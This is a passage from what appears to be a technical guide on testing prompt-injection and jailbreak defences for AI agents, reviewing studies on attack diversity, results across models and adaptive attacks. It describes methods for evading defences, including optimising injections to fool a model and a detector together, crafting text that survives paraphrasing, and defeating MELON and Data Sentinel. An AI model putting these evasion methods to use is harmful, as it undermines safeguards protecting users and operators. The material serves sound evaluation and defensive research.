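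The study also tested conversations that split a harmful goal over four turns, while a sixth defence monitored them. DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3.1 had both refused all 100 single-turn prompts without any defence, but 75.7% of these conversations succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and 5.0% against OLMo 3.1. The study didn't run the conversations without the monitor, so it can't show whether the monitor helped. A perfect score on single-turn attacks was still a poor guide to how well a model resisted multi-turn ones.

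*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for prompt injection, where many defences first reported as effective later showed limited robustness on more diverse data and attacks.

### Thousands of attacks and few ideas

A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee variety. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026), Zorz reported on an experiment in which a larger collection of successful attacks produced a weaker defence. The original study is *PIPETTE*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026).

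One study compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two tools that train a model by trial and error to write prompt injections. Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. PISmith found 7,132 successful injections and succeeded on 68.8% of the combinations, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33.4%. The researchers then trained one version of Qwen3-4B to resist each tool's injections and tested both versions on 40 new combinations, using three attacks that were not used to train either version. The strongest of the three succeeded 47.5% of the time against the version trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

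The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons, which covered two models and two training methods, but the evidence that it did harm is weak. The first comparison was 19 tasks against 11 out of 40 (p ≈ 0.1 in Fisher's exact test, though a paired test might give a lower value). The other three differed by only one or two tasks, and one of them favoured the larger collection. According to Zorz, simple attacks had already broken all 40 tasks on the unprotected model. The results support the more modest conclusion that thousands of extra successful attacks brought no clear benefit.

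He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept reusing a few ideas, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools encourage variety only in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy a measure of this variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure how varied the ideas were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. Another model then rated how well the strategies explained a separate set of attacks, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer's collection on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20, and for PISmith's it stalled or fell after the early stages. A tool that the researchers rewarded for finding new strategies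 reached about 0.60. The scores are only indirect evidence of repetition because they depend on the judgement of language models and on one set of comparison attacks.

A tester can do a simpler version of this check by hand, by writing one sentence on why each attack should work without mentioning the attack's topic. This often shows that two differently worded attacks rely on the same technique.

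### Building a grid of attacks

A grid makes gaps in coverage visible before the test begins. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues used one in Rainbow Teaming, an automated method that looks for an effective attack for every combination of risk category and attack style. A grid for prompt injections might have these dimensions:

| Dimension | Example levels |
|---|---|
| Attack family | role-play, encoding, persuasion, false claims of authority, false claims that the task is finished |
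| Delivery route | email, web page, tool result |
| Language | English, another common language, a language rare in training data |
| Turns | one, several |
| Goal | leak data, send a message, move money, delete files, give false information |

Defining the families is the hard part. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated prompt-injection testing, notes that two existing lists of techniques have overlapping categories, so the same attack could be counted twice. A practical rule is to put two attacks in the same family if a fix for one would probably stop the other. Some attacks combine several ideas. The human attackers in the study by Li and colleagues labelled each jailbreak with only its dominant tactic, which keeps the counts simple but leaves out the combinations.

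Eight families, three routes, three languages, two kinds of conversation and five goals give 720 combinations. A small test can't run them all, but 40 well-chosen attacks can include every pair of levels at least once, so that each family appears with each goal, each route with each language, and so on. The tester should write a new template for each attack within a family where possible, since this lowers ρ. Some combinations will make no sense and need replacing.

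Each family also needs some attacks that work on the undefended model. Otherwise the family's cells in the grid are filled but can't show a defence preventing anything, as with the template above that never succeeded.

### Holding out whole families

Developers often tune a defence on known attacks by training on them, adjusting a filter's threshold or rewriting a prompt until the attacks fail. Testing the defence on those same attacks mostly measures how well the tuning worked. Splitting the attacks at random into tuning and test sets doesn't solve the problem, because rewordings of the same idea end up in both sets.

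It is better to hold out whole families of attacks. The developer tunes the defence on some families, and the tester measures it on the others. A developer with few families can leave out one at a time, retune the defence on the rest and test it on the one left out. This gives a result for every family, though each result is for a slightly different version of the defence.

This mattered for the Llama model in the LessWrong study, whose training protected it much less well against attacks that used different techniques and tools. He et al. separated training and testing further by taking the tasks for each from different benchmarks and testing with unseen attack methods.

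An outside tester usually can't retune a commercial defence and may not know what it was tuned on, so the safest attack families to test with are those published after the defence was finished. Testers should use held-out families only once, because changing the defence after seeing the results makes those families part of the tuning.

Holding out families in a small test leaves few attacks to measure with. If each of the eight templates in the invented test is its own family and the tester holds out two, the held-out set has only 10 attacks. With ρ = 0.5, they count as about 3 independent attacks, so even if none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 59%.

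### Reporting each family separately

An overall attack success rate depends on the tester's mix of attack families, but an attacker can stick to the one that works. Suppose a tester runs 59 attacks from each of eight families and 24 of the 472 succeed. The overall rate is 5.1%, but if all 24 came from one family, that family's rate is 41%, which only a breakdown by family would show. Bowyer and colleagues similarly think that the sub-tasks of large benchmarks should be analysed separately.

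Dividing the attacks among families makes each sample smaller. If five attacks from one family all fail, the 95% upper bound on that family's success rate is 45%, even if the five are independent. Bringing the bound below 5% for each of eight families takes 59 independent attacks per family, or 472 in total, all of which must fail. Each bound would still have a 5% chance of being too low. For the bounds to hold for all eight families together with 95% confidence, each would have to be 8.2%.

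A tester with a limited budget can choose fewer families and test them properly, starting with those that work best on the undefended model or could do the most damage. The report should name the families left out. If the tester prefers broad coverage, as in the invented test, the report should show the results as eight rows of 0 out of 5, each with its undefended count. The 20% bound applies to attacks from similar families in the same proportions, and the rows show how little evidence there is about each family.

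## What a test on one model shows about others

All the attacks in the invented test ran on one model, so the bounds calculated from the results apply only to that model. People who read about a defence often want to use it on a different model.

### Why a defence works better on some models

A defensive prompt is an instruction, so it protects a model only as far as the model follows it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that tells an agent to obey only the user's original request, with a reminder after everything the agent reads. The prompt cut average attack success across five models from 58.2% to 14.3% on tasks chosen because attacks on them often worked. Its effect on completion of the user's tasks was less consistent, with a rise of 42.4 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a fall of 16.9 on Gemma 3 12B.

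A model's prior safety training determines how much a defence can improve its resistance to attacks. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) sent 94 prompt injections to ten small open models with no defence. Four models failed on 31% to 71% of them. The other six resisted all 94, so no defence could have shown a benefit on those six. Two of the six, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, often returned nothing rather than a useful refusal.

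A model's skill matters when the defence requires the model to perform a task. In one defence that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the model first rewrites incoming text to remove any commands. Attack success fell by 16.3 points on average but rose by 2.5 on GPT-4o mini and 4.9 on Qwen 2.5 14B. Some models may have kept the planted instruction when they rewrote the text. The rises could also be due to chance, because they are small and the defended runs on these two models covered only seven of the ten tasks.

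A model's size is a poor guide to its vulnerability. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 failed on 71% of the injections, while the 4-billion-parameter version failed on none. Nguyen and colleagues found that the larger model was less vulnerable in the Llama and Gemma families but more vulnerable among the Qwen models, which came from two generations.

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Nguyen and colleagues give a dated version for only 2 of their 12 commercial models. They list most of the others as "latest", which means whichever version the provider was serving at the time. Anyone who repeats the test a year later may be testing a different model.

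### Defences that work through the model and rules outside it

Added instructions and extra training work by changing what the model does, so their effects have to be measured again on each model. By contrast, the output filter tested by Deep and colleagues is a rule enforced by ordinary code, so it blocks the same verbatim leaks whichever model produces them, though models may differ in how often they leak a secret in another form. The team compared three models in this experiment, and each leaked all three secrets, so the models' own resistance was not enough.

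Results for a separate filter that screens inputs carry over only partly to other models. The filter flags the same attacks whichever model it protects, but its prevention rate depends on which attacks would have worked without it. Suppose a filter blocks 30 of the 40 attacks in the invented test. If 24 attacks succeed on one model and the filter blocks all of them, the prevention rate is 100%. If 20 attacks succeed on another model and the filter misses 10 of them, the rate is 50%.

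*Beyond Instruction Override* provides a good test of a rule outside the model. It ran seven defences on the same five models, with 1,433 attacked runs for each combination. One defence, CaMeL, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks an action unless its key details, such as a recipient or an amount, come from a trusted source. Across the five models, attack success ranged from 11.1% to 23.2% without a defence and from 1.0% to 1.7% with CaMeL. However, the agents completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 95.3% without it, so part of this uniform protection may come from the agents getting very little done.

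Nguyen and colleagues had less success with similar rules. They adapted CaMeL's principle, and a system called Progent that allows only listed actions, to agents that type commands into a computer. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attack success on any of five models, and with Progent the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. The scoring may explain part of this result, because it counted an agent as compromised if the injection influenced its decisions, so an attempt that the rule blocked could still count as a success. The adaptations were also only partial versions of the original systems.

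| Kind of defence | What should carry over to another model | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or training | Little beyond a reason to try it | Attack success, completed tasks, refusals of harmless requests |
| Separate filter on inputs | The share of a given set of attacks that it flags, and its false alarms | The prevention rate |
| Filter on outputs | Which texts it blocks | How often the model produces harmful text that it misses |
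| Fixed rule on actions | The guarantee that forbidden actions can't happen | Harm done through permitted actions, completed tasks |

The guarantee in the last row also depends on the rule covering every route to the forbidden action in the new system.

### Why more attacks on one model don't help

Write τ (tau) for the standard deviation of a defence's true effect across models, and σ for the standard deviation of the change in outcome from one attack to another. If a tester picks one model at random and runs n independent attacks on it, the standard error of the result, as an estimate of the average effect across models, is

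√(τ² + σ²/n)

When a test on one model is used to estimate a defence's average effect across models, the standard error is √(τ² + σ²/n), where τ is the standard deviation of the effect between models, σ is the standard deviation across attacks on one model, and n is the number of attacks. Adding attacks shrinks only the second term. If τ is 20 percentage points and σ is 46, the standard error is 21.3 points with 40 attacks and 20.0 points with 4,000. Estimating τ requires testing at least two models.

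Suppose a tester tries the defence from the invented test on five models, and attack success falls by 50, 45, 40, 10 and 5 percentage points. The average fall is 30 points, with a standard deviation of 20.9. If each figure came from 40 independent attacks, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7, so most of the variation reflects real differences between the models.

A 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from 4 to 56 points. Someone who wants to use the defence on a sixth model needs a prediction interval instead, which is a range for the result on one new model:

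mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of models, and t is a multiplier that widens the interval because s is estimated from so few of them. For five models, t is 2.776 and the interval is 30 ± 63.6, or about −34 to 94 points. The defence might stop nearly every attack on the sixth model or make attacks considerably more successful.

This calculation assumes that the five models are a random sample from the same population as the sixth, that they are independent of each other, and that effects across models follow a bell curve. All three assumptions are doubtful. Testers choose models that are popular, cheap or easy to run. The five results look more like two groups than a bell curve. A fall of 94 points is possible only on a model where at least 94% of attacks work without the defence.

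The interval can be much too narrow if some of the models were developed from the same original model. If the first three were versions of one model and the other two were versions of another, the tester would have only two independent results, the group averages of 45 and 7.5 points. An interval based on two results would be wider than the whole possible range from −100 to 100. Models from different developers can share weaknesses too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes universal attacks that worked for 21 of 41 attacker goals and on several model families.

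With 20 models and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −15 to 75 points. It would still be wide because the effect varies between models, but the tester could estimate its width much more reliably.

### One prompt on five models

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, June 2026) gives real results of this kind. The study paired language models with a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver's answer was always correct, and the model only had to report what that answer meant. The attacker planted text in the formula or in a note beside it to make the model report the opposite conclusion. The defence was a hardened prompt stating that the formula and notes were untrusted and that the solver's answer was final.

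Across four attack templates, the hardened prompt cut average attack success from 0.61 to 0.14. Each rate below comes from 96 runs:

| Model | Without the hardened prompt | With it | Fall in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 65 | 71% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.14 | 67 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.24 | 30 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.53 | 0.06 | 47 | 89% |
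| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.28 | 0.01 | 27 | 96% |

Qwen has the smallest fall in points despite the largest relative reduction, because its attack success started at only 28%. Llama's result is weak on both measures. Testing only Qwen would have suggested that the prompt nearly eliminates these attacks, and testing only Llama that it stops little more than half. The prediction interval for the fall in a sixth model runs from −10 to 104 points. The bell-curve assumption behind it is crude, since attack success can't fall by more than 100 points. The models also may not be independent, because DeepSeek has built its 8-billion-parameter R1 models on Llama and Qwen models, and both families are in the panel.

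How well each attack worked depended on the model. One blunt note succeeded on Llama in 83% of undefended runs but never on Qwen, while a subtler note worked on Qwen 58% of the time. A tester using one model and one template could have reached very different conclusions depending on which they chose.

Huang and Deng also wrote two templates to counter the hardened prompt. One included a statement that the warning about untrusted text did not apply to it, and succeeded in 0.43 of the defended runs. The other was written to look like a system message and succeeded in 0.22, slightly more than the 0.18 for the best of the original four. They report these two rates only as averages over the five models. An average of 0.43 could mean that the first template worked fairly well on every model, or that it always worked on two models and almost never on the rest.

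Huang and Deng's preferred remedy is a short program that reads the solver's answer and reports what follows from it, regardless of what the model has written. This eliminates false conclusions on any model, provided that the formula correctly represents the user's question. In the systems they describe, a language model writes the formula, so that step still has to be tested for each model.

### How far effects varied in other tests

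A large panel of models doesn't always mean much evidence about the defence. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran 250 jailbreak prompts on each of seven open models. Attack success without a defence ranged from 17.2% on Llama 3 8B to 62.0% on Mistral 7B. But they tested defences on only two of the models, with 20 prompts each:

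| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Reminder to refuse harmful requests | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 60% | 5% |
| Keyword filter | 35% | 25% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50% | 45% |

The reminder cut attack success by 40 points on both models, but with so few prompts, its true effects on the two could differ by 30 points or more. Paraphrasing seems to have helped a great deal on Llama and not at all on Mistral. The rise on Mistral, from 10 successes to 12, could easily be chance. The 50-point gap between paraphrasing's effects on the two models is less likely to be chance, because its standard error is about 20 points. A more serious problem is that the scorer looked for refusal phrases but missed those with curly apostrophes. In the main test, at least 49 of the 102 successes it counted on Llama 3.1 8B were really refusals. Llama's 45%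 baseline may therefore be too high, which would exaggerate the benefit of every defence that appeared to work on it.

Jaiswal and colleagues tested five defences on six models, but they used a new and harder set of prompts for the defended runs, so the results can't be used to calculate how much a defence changed attack success on any model. With a defensive system prompt, attack success was near zero on Qwen 3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, and about 39% on Llama 3.2 3B. This gap doesn't establish that the defence worked less well on Llama, because Llama was also much more vulnerable without any defence. It complied with 36 of 73 jailbreak prompts, compared with 8 for Qwen and 1 for DeepSeek.

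Some defences have had similar effects on several models. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports relative reductions of 75% to 85% on three models for a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), a simpler defence, repeating the user's prompt, roughly halved average attack success on each of three models. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, however, the relative reduction from repeating the user's request ranged from 24% to 58% across five models, so similar results on three models are weak evidence that a fourth will match them.

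The tests that used the same attacks with and without the defence allow a direct comparison. Negative figures mean that attack success rose:

| Defence | Test | Models | Fall in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened prompt | Huang and Deng | 5 | 27 to 67 | 56% to 96% |
| Repeating the user's request | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 5 | 3 to 10 | 24% to 58% |
| Removing suspected injections | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 5 | 6 to 15 | 53% to 66% |
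| Progent | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 5 | −2 to 5 | −7% to 24% |
| CaMeL | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 5 | 10 to 22 | 89% to 94% |
| Adjusting internal activity | *CounterSteer* | 3 | 17 to 42 | 75% to 85% |
| Training with Meta SecAlign | Nguyen and colleagues | 2 | 14 to 22 | 55% to 74% |

A defence's reduction in attack success, measured in percentage points, depends heavily on how vulnerable the model was without it. The relative reduction therefore usually shows better whether a defence works equally well on different models. CaMeL's effect varies between models by a factor of two in percentage points but hardly at all in relative terms. When few attacks succeed without the defence, though, one or two outcomes can change the relative reduction a lot, so a report should give both figures.

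### Dividing a budget between models and attacks

If a tester runs n attacks on each of k models, the standard error of the average effect is

√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

With the same τ and σ as before, a budget of 200 attacks could be divided in these ways:

| Models | Attacks on each | Standard error of the average effect | Upper bound for one model if no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20.3 points | 1.5% |
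| 5 | 40 | 9.5 points | 7.2% |
| 10 | 20 | 7.1 points | 14% |
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 points | 26% |

Using more models gives a better estimate of the average effect but a looser bound for each model. The formula assumes that every model faces its own random sample of attacks. Running the same attacks on all of them makes the models easier to compare, but adding models then can't remove the error that comes from the choice of attacks.

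If preparing each additional model takes as much work as running c attacks, the most efficient number of attacks per model is about √c × σ/τ. With c = 100, this is 10 × 46/20, or 23. Testers rarely know τ in advance, so a sensible start is a small trial on four or five models from different developers, excluding any on which too few attacks work without the defence. If the defence has similar effects on these models, most of the remaining effort can go into more varied attacks; if the effects differ widely, it should go into testing more models. Each model also needs its own harmless-task control, because the same defence can leave one model working normally and another almost inactive, as the training in the LessWrong study did.

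A single-model study is the right choice for a company that wants to know whether its own product is safe. The company can spend its whole budget on attacks against that product, and variation between models doesn't matter until it changes the model. A failure on one model is also enough to refute a claim that a defence works on every model.

The test should use the product's own software as well as its model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked on models in a simple test agent and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% of the attacks worked again, though regression to the mean probably explains some of that drop.

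The company should record the exact model version and repeat a fixed set of attacks whenever the version might have changed. If an update raised the attack success rate from almost nothing to 10%, 40 independent attacks would have a 98.5% chance of at least one success. If the rate rose to only 1%, the chance would be 33%.

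## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A static attack set, like the eight templates in the invented test, measures only resistance to known attacks. Adding more attacks of the same kind makes this measurement more precise but does not extend it to new attacks.

Prompt injections can succeed far more often when the attacker adapts them to the defence. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections in web content, tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of the tasks. An attacker who could revise the injection after each failure succeeded on 30.7% of the tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five agents. Some of that rise comes from having up to 64 tries instead of one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that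 adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones against every type of defence it tested on Llama 3.1 8B.

A static test can also miss the weakness that a defence is supposed to fix. AgentDojo's standard attack had a 0% success rate when Nasr and colleagues ran it on GPT-5 Mini with no defence. Their own attack, which rewrote each injection in response to the model's behaviour, succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

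### From ciphers to image classifiers

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers still follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Attackers can read a published defence, buy the product that uses it or work out the design by trial and error. A defence that depends on secrecy may therefore stop working without warning.

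Defences for image classifiers have also failed against attacks designed for them. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers proposed many defences that seemed to prevent this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke such defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Some of the defences had only hidden the gradient, which attackers use to find effective changes, without fixing the underlying weakness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke more defences with adaptive attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken defences published at leading conferences.

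"The Attacker Moves Second" argues that language model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade ago. Many papers reuse a fixed list of old prompts, or run a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defence. Adaptive testing is also harder for language models, because skilled people still often beat the automated attacks available in 2025. For image classifiers, a tester can run a program instead, since algorithms that need little computation attack them far better than people can.

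### Working out what the defence assumes

An adaptive test begins with a written statement of what has to be true of an attack for the defence to stop it. The attacker then looks for attacks of which it isn't true. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, chose an attack to suit each of eight defences in this way. Some examples from their work and from Nasr and colleagues:

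| Defence | What it assumes | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request | The injection distracts the model from the user's task | Present the attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's task |
| Filter for unusual text | Attacks contain strings that look like gibberish | Search only for text that reads naturally |
| Paraphrasing | The attack depends on its exact wording | Prepare text that turns into the attack when paraphrased |
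| Trained detector | New attacks resemble the ones it has seen | Search for text that fools the detector and the model together |
| Training on known attacks | The model's resistance extends to new attacks | Search for new attacks against the trained model |

Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model and the detector, so it could calculate how each change to the injected text would affect both. Against a detector, the attacker minimised

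α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect

L_attack is small when the agent is likely to start the attacker's action, L_detect is small when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless, and α sets the balance between them. One detector had caught 61% of the original injections, but it caught 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

The test used 100 cases and two small models, Vicuna 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On both models, the adaptive attacks got past each defence in more than half of the cases. On Llama, the original injections had worked only 9% of the time with no defence. The main comparison is between adaptive attacks on defended agents and the original injections on undefended ones, so the results show that the attacks can get past the defences, but not that the defences are useless.

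The designers of a defence are well placed to find its weak assumptions, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend some time trying to break it by hand. Huang and Deng did this on a small scale by writing two templates to attack their own hardened prompt.

### Deciding what the attacker knows and sees

The threat model should specify the attacker's access before the test starts. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have the model's internal parameters, those who see the probabilities of its possible outputs, and those who see only the finished output. The attacker's knowledge of the user's request also matters, because an attacker who knows exactly what the user will ask can tailor an injection to it, while one who doesn't needs an injection that works for many requests.

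Google DeepMind applied this second, harder requirement when it tested Gemini (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The attacker tries to make an agent send out private data, such as a passport number, but knows neither the data nor the conversation it appears in. The researchers optimised each injection on one set of synthetic conversations and tested it on 500 others. In every setting, at least one of three automated attacks found an injection that worked on over 70% of the unseen conversations against an undefended Gemini 2.0. For each attack, they reported the best of up to about 20 injections, chosen by their results on the test conversations, which inflates the success rate through a winner's curse. With 500 conversations, this would add at most about 4 percentage points to a rate near 70%.

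Experiments can measure how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and flags an attack if the same tool calls appear in both runs. In tests by Nasr and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who had not been told about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker who knew how it worked used injections that took effect only in the run with the user's real request, and succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the design secret would have stopped at most a fifth of the attacks.

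### Running the attack and checking it

Most adaptive attacks repeat a cycle in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores how close each came to success, and uses the best to write the next batch. A score that records only success or failure gives the attacker little information when nearly every candidate fails. In one attack from the Gemini study, Shi and colleagues therefore scored candidates by how many characters separated the model's output from the tool call the attacker wanted. For their search attack, Nasr and colleagues used another model's rating from 1 to 10, along with written feedback.

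The attacker has to face the whole defended system at once. If half of a set of attacks get past a filter and half beat the model behind it, the share that do both could be anything from 0% to 50%. Attacks that are better at fooling the model can be worse at evading the filter. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes an email competition in which the attacks that detectors caught had fooled the email assistant much more often than those the detectors missed.

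Two controls show whether the attack is any good. The first is to run the same method on the undefended system, adapting it to that system from scratch. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains an attacker for each target model and reports its success on undefended and defended versions. The second is to attack a deliberately weakened defence, such as a filter with its threshold set to catch only blatant attacks. An attacker who beats the undefended model but not this filter has probably not learned to handle filters at all, so failing against the full-strength version would be little evidence that the defence works.

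The tester should then raise the attacker's budget until the success rate levels off. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues could use 800 queries per scenario, but its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200. That won't always be enough. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, the strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour lasted 247 to 277 rounds before they failed, so a tester who stopped at 200 rounds would have seen no serious leak.

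Somebody has to read the successful attacks, because an attacker that optimises a score will also exploit faults in the score. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, a defence that trains a model to separate instructions from data. Their automated attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo the phrase without testing the defence. They checked all their attacks by hand for such tricks.

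### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The best-known adaptive test of these defences appeared in October 2025 and later at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. They used four kinds of attacker:

- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose better wording
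- reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work
- a search in which a model rewrites the most promising earlier attacks
- people, in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes

For each defence they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. Most of the defences fell to more than 90% of attacks.

Two of the prompting defences are spotlighting, which marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request. Static attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third, RPO, adds optimised text to stop jailbreaks, and 98% of the attacks written by reinforcement learning succeeded against it.

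Defences that train the model did no better. Circuit Breakers, which is aimed at jailbreaks, and StruQ both failed in every case tested. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. *Learning to Inject* (2026) suggests that these defences fail because a trained attacker invents injections outside any fixed set of attacks that a defence could have learned from.

Three of the four filters let through at least 90% of attacks when protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The last group of defences, which includes MELON and Data Sentinel, relies on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. The attacker bypassed Data Sentinel every time.

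Some of the results on AgentDojo, from 80 scenarios, show how much depends on the model:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | User tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
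| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

When spotlighting was used on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, the static attack succeeded 1% of the time and the search attack 99%. This is the source of the 1% in the well-known claim that attack success against spotlighting rises from 1% to over 95%. On Gemini with spotlighting, the static attack already succeeded 28% of the time.

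On GPT-5 Mini, no more than 75% of attacks succeeded against any defended system in the table. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the Gemini results but not the fall from 75% to 47% with spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. They expect a bigger budget to bring high success rates on that model too, which would mean that spotlighting only slowed the attacker down, but they did not test this. PIGuard also reduced attack success on Gemini, but it cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

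Nasr and colleagues warn against using their rates to rank defences. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the benchmarks, attacks and definitions of success differ. For Data Sentinel, for example, they measured how accurately the model performed the attacker's task. They also left systems such as CaMeL and Tool Filter, which plan the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, out of the 12 defences they tested, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore attacks, but provide little evidence about fixed rules on actions.

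In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack had tried, at least one participant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. However, this compares a crowd with one automated run. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search attack beat the other two. The participants also didn't know that a defence might be in place. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence, which would make the test harder for a defence to pass.

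### Large public competitions

Abdelnabi and colleagues told their participants much more. Their competition simulated an assistant that reads a user's email, and attackers had to write an email that made the assistant send a message without permission. Participants knew how the defences worked and which stages each attempt had passed, but could not see the system prompt, the tool names or the assistant's reply. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. Between the phases, the organisers improved the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, so both sides adapted.

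The attempts contained 208,095 different emails. About 29,000 of these made the assistant call the tool correctly, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defences. The detectors stopped roughly nine in ten of the emails that fooled the model, even though the attackers knew about the detectors. Combining defences reduced the attackers' success considerably. Attackers had to make five to six times as many attempts against a language model acting as a detector as against ordinary text classifiers.

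The organisers later replayed the collected attacks on other models. Against Meta SecAlign, 32% of them succeeded, compared with less than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks. A replay is a static test, so the collected attacks were more effective than the usual benchmark attacks even without further adaptation.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe a competition to attack 13 leading models without extra defences. They asked companies to switch off any filters that normally protect the models. The 464 participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action to trigger. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for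 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, because real attackers would know less. But the rates include failed experiments and attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

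The competition results also suggest that testers should take their starting attacks from a strong model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. A tester who replays attacks collected from a weak model may wrongly conclude that a stronger one is safe.

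Adaptive tests count success in such different ways that their rates can't be compared directly:

| Test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Cases in which a specially built attack worked | Over 50% for each defence |
| Nasr and colleagues, search attack | Scenarios beaten within 800 queries | 71% to 99% with the defences above on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini | Unseen conversations on which the best injection worked | Over 70% in every setting, with no defence |
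| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Different emails that fooled the assistant and escaped the defences | About 1.4% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Individual attempts that worked | 0.5% to 8.5%, with no filters |

### Whether one success is enough to refute a defence

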